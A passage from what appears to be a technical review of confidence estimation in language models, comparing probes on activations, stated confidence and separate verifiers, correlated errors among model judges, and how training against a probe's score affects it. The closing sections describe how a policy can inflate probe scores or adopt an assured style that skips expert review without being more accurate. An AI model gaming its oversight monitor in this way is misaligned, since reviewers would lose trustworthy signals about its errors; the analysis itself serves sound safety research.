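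In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Charles Corbière, Nicolas Thome and colleagues introduced ConfidNet, which estimates a classifier's confidence with a separate network. They first trained an image classifier and fixed its weights. They then trained a confidence network on top of it to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. This target is more informative than a right-or-wrong label when a classifier makes few mistakes on its training images. Finally, they copied the classifier's feature-extraction layers and continued training on the copy, so that the features could adapt to predicting failure without changing the classifier.

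In *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019), Donggeun Yoo and In So Kweon had a different goal: choosing which unlabelled images were most worth paying someone to label. They attached a module to the classifier to predict its loss on each image. Because losses shrink during training, the module learned only which of two images would have the larger loss, not the size of either loss. The module and classifier trained jointly for the first 120 of 200 passes through the data. Yoo and Kweon then stopped the module's gradient from reaching the classifier, so the classifier trained only for classification during the remaining passes.

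*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath, Tom Conerly and colleagues, brought the approach to large language models. Their head estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question before the model has answered it. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. They preferred a head to asking the model in words because they could read it at any token. They fine-tuned the whole network along with the head. Because the labels described answers sampled before this fine-tuning, the tuned network worked much like ConfidNet's copy.

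Most current studies of language models fit a probe to a frozen network, as all the 2026 studies below do. This leaves a general-purpose model unchanged and lets researchers try hundreds of probes on one set of saved activations. ConfidNet's target and the hints both assumed a fixed list of classes, which free text does not have, so studies now use labels of right and wrong instead. Methods like CREDO still use joint training, with a calibration loss that trains the policy's own weights. P(IK) is now used mainly as a control, to check whether a probe has learned anything about the answer beyond how hard the question is.

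### Probes compared with stated confidence

The most direct comparison comes from Sarfati and colleagues, who asked three models to forecast news events using retrieved articles. One, EF-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The other two, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are general models. The probes read the prompt and the model's reasoning but not its final answer.

| Forecasting model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
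|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe is better calibrated in every row. For EF-8B, the stated probabilities were roughly right below 0.5 and much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on two sets of questions from other sources. Its calibration error was 0.064 on sport, against 0.089 for the stated probabilities, and 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, against 0.178. Its error was larger on both sets than on the main test.

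Better calibration alone is weak evidence that activations contain more information than the model's stated confidence, because the comparison did not rescale the stated numbers. Ranking is the better test, and for EF-8B the probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well. The EF-8B probe also reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, so much of the information it used was about the question.

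The two GLM models give better support, because their probes ranked forecasts better by about 0.1. Some of that advantage may come from reasoning that already contains a draft answer or a probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept a lead of 0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. GLM-4.7-Flash's lead fell to 0.055. Its interval just includes zero, and only 423 forecasts were left to test.

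The difference between the models fits the argument for self-report. EF-8B's developers trained it for this task, and its prompt includes a scoring rule for confidence that equals RLCR's reward minus 1. Its stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as its activations did. The general models had no such training, and their stated confidence did worse. Three models are too few to establish that training made the difference, but it would explain why the activations added nothing to EF-8B's ranking.

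In mathematics, however, Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO's recipe, which rewards stated confidence separately from the answer. They then fitted a probe to the model's activations at the last token before the final answer, using 3,999 competition problems, and tested it on 580 answers to questions from harder contests. The probe's AUROC was 0.929. The best alternative, the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, reached 0.865, so stated confidence scored no higher. Rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated, at 0.125 against the probe's 0.143 (lower is better). On the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's lead in AUROC was larger, at 0.894 against 0.752.

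After DCPO's training, the activations therefore still held information that the model's stated confidence did not reflect. On trivia questions, however, *Rewarding Doubt* produced stated confidence that ranked answers better than a probe did. A designer choosing between stated confidence and a probe would need to rescale the stated numbers, then compare the two on the task at hand.

To find influences missing from the written reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time from EF-8B's prompt and compared the new forecast with the old. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The probe's score still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the article's influence, but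 the stated probability did reflect it, so this is stronger evidence against relying on explanations than against relying on self-reported confidence.

### Probes trained to predict something else

Some of the highest AUROCs in this literature measure how well probes detect inserted errors, not whether answers are right. Goel and colleagues gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Their probes distinguished the altered text from the original with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997, and stayed above 0.91 on every kind of error missing from the fitting data. The models' stated confidence collapsed to very high or very low values, and answers at the two extremes were wrong about equally often.

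But the same probe scores did no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The probe had learned to give a high score to any text with an error, and every text in this second test contained one. Its training labels did not separate errors that the model recovers from and errors that it does not, which probably explains the result. The study shows that activations can encode a fact left unstated in the model's output. It doesn't show that activations predict wrong answers better than the model's words do, and it leaves open how a probe fitted to correctness would have performed.

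In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a different target, the model's own judgment of its answer. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. A probe on the newline token just after the answer predicted the model's yes or no with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of other signals, including stated confidence and the correctness of the answer, reached 0.908. Among wrong answers only, the gap widened to 0.958 against 0.715.

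The probe predicts the model's verdict very well here, but the verdict is often wrong. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Treated as a two-valued score, the verdict has an AUROC of only 0.65 for correctness, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for the probability of the answer's tokens on the same questions. A probe that only reproduced the verdict would be a poor guide to which answers need review.

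The study's result on second attempts is more useful for review. After giving its verdict, the model could answer again, and it changed 856 of its wrong answers. The other signals did not predict which changes would produce a right answer (AUROC 0.475), while a probe on the same newline token reached 0.614. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.568 and 0.774. The probe kept its advantage when Kumaran and colleagues added a P(IK) estimate to the other signals, so differences in question difficulty don't explain it. With a stronger version of this signal, a system could send some doubtful answers back to the model and reserve the expert for errors the model can't fix.

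### When activations did no better

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which studies when models decline to answer, is less encouraging. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B hard factual questions with four options and fitted a probe for correctness at the last token before the answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.59 at its best layer. The model's rescaled probability for the option it chose, which is available with every answer without a probe, reached 0.62. The model's stated confidence reached 0.533, just above chance, but this was measured on 1,000 questions, about half as many as were used for the probe.

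This limits the same study's finding that activations hold information that stated confidence and the option probabilities lose. After the researchers controlled for both measures, the activations still predicted whether the model would later decline to answer, with an AUROC of 0.77. The additional information was therefore largely about what the model would do, and the result does not show that the activations held much more information about whether the model was right.

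### What could reconcile the results

Even without the planted errors and the verdicts, the correctness probes range from 0.59 on Gemma's factual questions to 0.93 on mathematics. The task explains some of this range. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 on trivia but 0.533 on the four-option questions, so correctness on the four-option questions was harder to predict from both its stated confidence and its activations.

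Guessing explains part of the difficulty. Gemma got 55% of the four-option questions right. If it knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest, about a quarter of its right answers were lucky, and nothing in its activations could separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even a perfect detector of guesses would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.86. The probe's 0.59 is far below that, so the model must also have been confidently wrong quite often, or the probe must have missed something.

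Other tasks give a probe easier clues. EF-8B was right on 86% to 94% of forecasts when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% otherwise, so a probe can score above chance just by detecting whether the articles mention the answer. Working through a mathematics problem may also leave traces of a failed calculation or an unfinished argument, while recalling a name leaves far fewer traces.

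Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma assesses an answer largely after writing it. Activations at the newline after the answer explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence on trivia questions, while those at the last token before the answer explained about 20%. When the researchers replaced the newline's activations with those from an answer the model was less sure of, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Intervening just before the answer had no such effect.

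The probe that scored 0.59 read activations at that earlier position, which may have been too early to capture the later assessment. But the argument has limits. In multiple-choice questions, the options are already in the prompt, and the activations before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence. EF-8B's probe also did as well before the reasoning as after it. The 75% figure concerns the confidence the model will state, which is only loosely related to whether its answer is right.

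The amount of training data could matter too. The probe that scored 0.59 had 1,999 questions to learn from, and each activation vector contained 5,376 numbers. The GLM probes had 11,835 labelled forecasts, and EF-8B's had roughly 50,000. A probe with many weights and few examples tends to fit chance patterns in its sample, so 0.59 may understate what Gemma's activations contain. None of these studies varied the position, the target and the amount of data one at a time with the model and questions fixed, so how much each contributes is still a guess.

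For selective review, the relevant target is the correctness of the policy's own answers, and a probe should read a token after the answer wherever it can. It should then have to beat both rescaled stated confidence and the output probabilities, which need no access to the activations. (Whether another model could do as well from the text alone is a further comparison that these studies don't settle.)

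Labels may be the harder constraint. If only an expert's verdict is a reliable label, nearly 12,000 labels would be more than many reviewers could supply, and random audits would produce them slowly. The studies could also collect labels just once because their models were frozen, whereas a policy in training keeps changing both its answers and the activations behind them. Sarfati and colleagues raise the possibility that training a model to state what a probe can read might sharpen or degrade the internal signal, but they don't test it.

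## The case for a separate model, and what it can know about another model's errors

Training a policy keeps changing the activations that a head or probe reads. A verifier with its own weights avoids this problem because updates to the policy don't change those weights. But it may have less information about the policy's errors. If some of them show up only in the policy's own activations, a separate model that reads the policy's answers will miss them, however capable it is.

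### What can be separate

A verifier with separate weights can still share the policy's errors. A frozen copy of the policy, saved before training starts, learned from the same data, so it repeats any factual error the policy had already learned. A model from another developer learned from partly different data. A verifier that takes the policy's activations as input has the same problem as a probe, even though its own weights stay fixed.

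Most verifiers read text. The policy's output can't influence a verifier that reads only the question, but such a verifier, like a probe at the end of the question, can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A verifier that also reads the answer can check it, and one that reads the reasoning may find a faulty step. However, the policy writes both the answer and the reasoning, so it can change the inputs that reveal the most about its errors.

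| | Prompted judge | Trained correctness predictor | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A general model asked whether an answer is right | A model fine-tuned on graded answers | The policy's weights, saved and held fixed |
| Cost before use | Almost none | Thousands of graded answers and a training run | Storage, plus graded answers if a probe reads it |
| Cost per answer | High if the judge reasons in writing | One pass over the text, often by a small model | One pass by a model as large as the policy |
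| What it sees | Question, answer and usually the reasoning | Any of these | Any of these |
| What the policy writes | The answer and the reasoning | The same, or nothing if it reads only the question | The same |

Unlike the other two, a frozen copy preserves the encoding its probe was fitted to, however much the policy's own encoding changes. A network's activations depend only on its weights and the text, so a copy given the policy's prompt and answer computes the activations the policy would have had before training.

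Let V(x; φ) be a separate verifier's score for a text x, where φ denotes the verifier's weights. Training on the task reward updates the policy's weights θ but not φ, so a given text gets the same score before and after training. A probe's score depends on the policy's activations h(x; θ), so it can change for the same text even if the probe's own weights stay fixed. A designer can therefore test a verifier on a fixed set of texts and rely on the result for those texts throughout training. However, the policy will write different texts as it trains, and the verifier may score those less accurately (a later section covers such failures).

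### Whether a model can predict its own errors better

The main objection to separation is that no outsider can have all the policy's information about its chances of success. Lovén and colleagues' proof for a separate critic assumed that the critic does have all this information. A model can judge its own answer by rereading it, but another model can do the same, so testing the objection takes more than showing that a model assesses itself better than chance.

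Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same compute or less. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then guess their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. Temperature is very different from correctness, but the same standard applies here. The policy's activations are worth reading only if they predict its errors better than another model can with the same compute.

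Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on correctness in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in September 2025). They collected written answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and had a grader with the answer key mark each answer right or wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict these marks, each for its own answers and for the other's. The two networks have the same number of layers and the same width, so they should respond similarly to fine-tuning.

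| Whose answers | Which model predicts | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to subject knowledge, since Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama 78.3%. Hiding the answers removed most of that benefit. Qwen still led by 0.031 in predicting its own errors, but Llama had no lead in predicting Llama's. Averaged over both models' answers, a model predicted its own errors better than the other model did by about 0.01 when it saw only the question, and worse by about 0.02 when it also saw the answer.

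Xiao and colleagues put more weight on accuracy, where the differences are smaller still. But accuracy is a weak test here, because a predictor that labeled every answer correct would score about 83.5% for Qwen and 78.3% for Llama, as well as the fine-tuned models did when given only the question.

They also had five smaller models judge one another's answers without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.84. Gemma3-4B reached only 0.59 on its own answers and Mistral-7B only 0.63 on its own, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.82 and 0.84 on the same two sets. This is the closest evidence on prompting a frozen copy, since each model judged its own text with unchanged weights. It suggests that a copy will be a good judge only if the policy already was one.

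A related result concerns predicting a model's behaviour instead of its correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how a model's answers would change if the prompt were altered. When both were trained on the same record of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did.

### One predictor for many models

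A predictor that doesn't share the policy's weights can learn from the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues' Generalized Correctness Model is a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 graded answers from each of eight models, which range from 3 to 72 billion parameters. It takes as input the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "yes" when asked whether the answer is right. On average, it beat eight predictors, each trained on one model's answers, by 2.2 points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC.

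The next table compares it with the probability that the answering model itself, without training, assigns to "yes" on the same question, and with a predictor trained only on that model's record.

| Whose answers | Calibration error, own probability | Calibration error, single-model predictor | Calibration error, generalized | AUROC, own probability | AUROC, single-model predictor | AUROC, generalized |
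|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.219 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.197 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The last two rows are the most striking because the generalized predictor had never seen an answer from either model. But the comparison with the models' own probabilities gives the predictor an advantage, since nobody had trained these models to assess themselves or rescaled their probabilities. Methods such as RLCR improve self-report a great deal. On Qwen3-32B, the strongest of the four models, the predictor's lead in ranking was only 0.016.

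The predictor transferred less well to new subjects than to new models. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its calibration error was 0.105. Rescaling with 5% of the TriviaQA labels, roughly 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. An organization that wanted to set a review threshold could therefore reuse the existing ranking and collect only a modest number of expert verdicts to recalibrate it.

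In selective review, the generalized predictor let more answers go out unchecked. At an error rate of 5% among those answers, it passed 30.0% more than Llama3-70B's own probabilities did and 10.8% more than a single-model predictor. It took about an eighth of a second per answer. A prompted Qwen3-32B that was given five similar graded examples and wrote out its reasoning took 2.6 seconds, about 20 times as long, and ranked answers less well.

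Xiao and colleagues also varied the predictor's input. Giving it the chosen option as well as the question raised its accuracy by 7 points, and giving it the full response raised accuracy further. The extra gain came from how the answering model phrased and explained its choice. The policy controls its phrasing and explanations, so a policy whose reward depends on the verifier's score could change them without improving its answers.

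### What agreement between models hides

Two models tend to get the same questions right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this overlap can hide the advantage of using a model's own activations in predicting its errors.

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them both are right or both are wrong. A probe on B's activations predicts perfectly whether B will be right, but uses no information from A. If its predictions are applied to A, they are correct on those 800 questions. Now suppose a probe on A's own activations is correct about A 80% of the time on every kind of question. It is also correct on 800, so overall accuracy shows no advantage to using A's activations. But on the 200 questions where only one model is right, A's probe is correct on 160 and B's on none.

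Ashuach and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the last without its supporting paragraphs) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). To predict whether each model would answer correctly, they fitted one probe to that model's own activations and others to the activations of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. Every probe used activations from the last token of the question, before any answer existed.

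On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than other models' activations did. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so they may encode questions better. The models agreed on correctness for about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

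The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. Probes on each model's own activations now did better than the outside probes on all three factual sets, with a statistically significant difference in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still had no advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K the outside probes did better at most depths.

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. The gain in AUROC itself is therefore smaller. When the test also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own probe led by 0.034 on TriviaQA, which closed 6.8% of the gap. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. These figures average over layers. At the best layer, the three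 original models' own probes led by between 0.03 and 0.08 on factual questions. The signal is real, but even probes of a model's own activations were not much better than guessing on the disputed questions.

The test is also harder on outside probes than ordinary use would be. In the example, B's probe was as useful as A's over all 1,000 questions but scored zero on the disputed ones, because on those questions A is always wrong when B is right. Testing on disputed questions is a good way to find out whether private information exists, but the full question set is a better guide to how many errors a verifier would miss. For instance, an advantage of 5 percentage points in accuracy on a fifth of the questions adds only 1 point overall.

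The difference between subjects makes sense if factual errors depend on what a particular model has memorized. Whether Llama can recall an obscure name depends partly on chance in its training, whereas much of a mathematics problem's difficulty is visible in the problem itself. The results by layer are consistent with this explanation. On factual questions, a model's own activations had no advantage in early layers, but an advantage appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and grew from there. Topic familiarity still explains much of the performance on the factual sets, since a probe that saw only the names and nouns in a question kept between 54% and 75% of the above-chance performance.

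Xiao and colleagues scored their predictors on all questions, so agreement may have hidden a small advantage in their results too. But the probes in *Masked by Consensus* are given only the question, while a verifier is usually given the answer as well.

### Reading the text instead of the activations

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compares a probe with readers of the same visible text. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. The model worked through logic puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown. In cases where the first 48 tokens of reasoning had not yet given an answer, the probe read the model's activations over those tokens and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right.

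The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small model built for classifying text, reached 0.770 from the same 48 tokens. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552, and a classifier that weighs only which words appear reached 0.641.

That tie between the probe and DeBERTa depended on how the outputs were labelled. Ouro often keeps writing after it has answered, and the original labels used the last answer in the text. When Kirin relabelled the outputs by their first answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777.

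A second set of 1,164 harder puzzles used the first answer from the start, and the text readers still performed well on it. To rule out puzzle difficulty as an explanation, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. In 73 such pairs from questions outside the training data, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, DeBERTa 72% and the word-based classifier 75%.

They may have detected haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its text than the right answer did in its own, and the probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs. In the remaining pairs, it picked the right answer only 52% of the time. A text reader can detect some of the same signs of haste, which would explain why access to the activations added so little. But the study covers only one small model and one artificial task, and a similar comparison on school mathematics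 was inconclusive.

In some tasks a separate model can do better than the model it assesses. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, although only half did. A probe on its activations separated the conclusions that followed from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.964, but a probe on the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from another developer, reached 0.990 on the same items. Whether a conclusion follows depends on the text, so a capable model can work it out without access to the first model. In ordinary question answering, where the model writes its own answer, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat activation probes on new data.

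The separate model may not need to be larger than the one it assesses. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained detectors to find the token at which an unsupported statement begins. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events, and guessing would score 0.005. On Mistral-7B's text, the best detector using Mistral's own activations scored 0.221, and the best one using the activations of SmolLM2, a model a quarter of its size, scored 0.242. But the test contained only 57 such tokens, and two simpler detectors did better with Mistral's own activations, so the result is closer to a tie than to an advantage for SmolLM2.

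The objection is therefore strongest for recall of facts before the model has answered, and the advantage there is small. Once the model has answered, these experiments give more reason to choose a capable verifier than one with access to the policy's activations. Neither kind of verifier helps with errors that it would make too.

### Shared mistakes

Researchers usually measure how far models share mistakes by giving them the same items and correlating their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

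The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent judges, so they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never take this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The number describes how well averaging cancels errors. It doesn't mean that any two of the judges would do as well as all nine.

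The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent. Having the judges reason in writing first raised the correlation to 0.456.

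Some of these errors may be disputes about labels, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models.

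These studies compare judges with each other, but selective review depends on whether the verifier makes the same errors as the policy. To see how much the same correlations could matter there, suppose a policy answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 80 wrong. The verifier answers each question itself and sends the policy's answer to an expert whenever their answers differ.

| Verifier | Wrong answers sent to review, out of 80 | Right answers sent to review, out of 920 |
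|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| 92% accurate, error correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, error correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The verifier misses 48 of the 80 errors if its errors are as correlated with the model's as leading models' errors are with each other. If its errors were independent, it would miss 6. A weaker verifier with more independent errors catches more of the model's errors, but it also sends a third of the right answers to review. A verifier that gives a graded score would do better than this all-or-nothing rule, but its most confident mistakes would cause the same problem.

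Choosing a verifier from another developer helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect of sharing a developer or base architecture, but also finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that errors become more similar as capability increases, and question difficulty explains little of this trend. A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper models built for making decisions, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors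 of one of them.

Mixing strong and weak models adds independence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five small ones, the panel was worth 3.83 independent votes, against 1.88 for the six alone. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, still below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. On a set of safety judgments where every model did worse, the mixed panel was the best of those tested, at 71.3%. Independence therefore helps most where no single verifier is very accurate.

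Training a correctness predictor on graded answers may help it catch mistakes it shares with the policy. A prompted judge that would make the same mistake as the policy will approve the wrong answer. A trained predictor can learn that models often fail on that kind of question, even if it would have made the same error itself. Xiao and colleagues' question-only predictors work this way, since they have no answer to check. Training does not guarantee this benefit. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with reinforcement learning, the error correlation fell only from 0.174 to 0.153. The judges' accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, so they may have learned too little for this to be a fair test.

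## What stopping the gradient removes and what it leaves

When a head or probe decides which answers skip review, the task reward depends on its score. Training could then backpropagate from the reward through the score to the activations, and learn which activations earn more reward. A stop-gradient on the score blocks that route, whereas the stop-gradients described so far were meant to keep the estimator's own loss from changing the policy. The reward can still favour high scores by a second route, and a short derivation separates the two.

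### The two parts of the gradient

For a fixed prompt, let π(y; θ) be the probability that a policy with weights θ writes the output y. The estimator reads the activations the network computes for y and returns a score s(y; θ). The reward R(y, s) may depend on both the output and the score. The expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

J(θ) = Σ π(y; θ) R(y, s(y; θ)).

The weights appear twice, in the probability of the output and inside the score, so the product rule gives two terms:

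∇J = Σ ∇π(y; θ) R(y, s) + Σ π(y; θ) (∂R/∂s) ∇s(y; θ).

Here ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights. Because ∇π equals π ∇log π, both terms are averages over outputs that the policy samples:

∇J = E[R ∇log π(y; θ)] + E[(∂R/∂s) ∇s(y; θ)].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for any average whose parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity averaged. The first part, the score-function term, makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative. ("Score" here is the statistical term for the derivative of a log-probability and is unrelated to confidence scores.) The second part, the pathwise term, keeps the text of each output fixed and changes the weights so that the network's activations for that text get a confidence score that earns a higher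 reward.

For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the activation vector is s(1 − s)w, which is 0.24w at a score of 0.6. The pathwise term therefore pushes the activations along w, the direction the probe reads, whether or not the answer has improved. If the task reward can also change the probe's weights, an even easier way to gain is to raise the constant b, which raises every score at once.

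The size of the pathwise term depends on how the reward uses the score. Under a hard threshold of 0.8, the reward changes only when the score crosses 0.8, so ∂R/∂s is zero everywhere else and undefined at 0.8. The review rule used so far therefore has no pathwise term to stop. Suppose instead that the rule is gradual, and an answer with score s skips review with probability s. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, its average reward is s + 0.6(1 − s), or 0.6 + 0.4s, so ∂R/∂s is 0.4. At a score of 0.6, the gradient on b is then 0.4 × 0.24, or 0.096. This gradient is positive for every answer that might be wrong, so training would inflate all of their scores.

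*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 essay discussed below, calls the two effects direct and indirect pressure. Direct pressure reaches the activations through the gradient that passes through the estimator, which is the pathwise term. Indirect pressure arises because outputs with favourable scores receive more reward and so become more common. It is part of the score-function term, which also contains everything the policy learns about the task.

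### What the stop-gradient deletes

*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines a stop-gradient as an operation that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero everywhere. Applying it to s doesn't change the value of R, so the score-function term stays the same. It does set ∇s to zero, so the pathwise term disappears.

Ordinary policy-gradient training of language models has no pathwise term, because the training program multiplies each output's reward by the gradient of the output's log-probability and never differentiates the reward. *REAL* (2026) points out that standard methods treat the reward as an external signal that does not depend on the policy's weights, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states the same condition before giving the policy-gradient formula. A reward that includes a probe's score breaks this condition,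 because the score depends on the weights. But the program can treat the score like any other number from a grader, and the update then contains only the score-function term. Adding a stop-gradient to such a program changes nothing, so it shouldn't count as an extra safeguard.

Without the pathwise term, the update is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. It equals the gradient computed with scores from a copy of the network saved just before the update. The next update uses scores from the changed network, so the score for a given text can change during training, whereas a permanently frozen copy would always give that text the same score.

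Some newer methods keep the pathwise term on purpose. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards written reasoning by the log-probability the policy gives to a reference answer after it. Its gradient has a policy-gradient term, which favours reasoning that makes the answer likely, and an ordinary supervised term, which trains the policy to give the answer after that reasoning. *REAL*, which trains models to grade text with a number, likewise combines a term for the reasoning with a term for the final grade. CREDO also depends on differentiating a confidence value.

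The boundary is also less clear in continuous flow language models, which adjust a vector of continuous values over many steps before turning it into text. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) explains that differentiating the reward of the finished text gives no signal, because a tiny change in the final values almost always produces the same words. Differentiating a learned estimate of the eventual reward at the intermediate values does give a signal. If a confidence estimator supplied part of that estimate, its derivative would reach the policy. A designer who wants to rule out direct pressure therefore has to check which quantities the program differentiates, because a method called "reinforcement learning" may still differentiate the estimator.

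### Two styles of answer

Indirect pressure does not require a derivative of the estimator, and it can occur even in a policy with a single adjustable weight. As before, answers scoring below 0.8 go to an expert, and unreviewed answers always receive a reward of 1. The policy can answer in a plain or an assured style, and is right 60% of the time in both. The probe scores plain answers at 0.6 and assured answers at 0.85, perhaps because assured answers were usually right in the data used to fit it. Plain answers therefore go to review and receive an average reward of 0.6, while assured answers skip review and receive 1.

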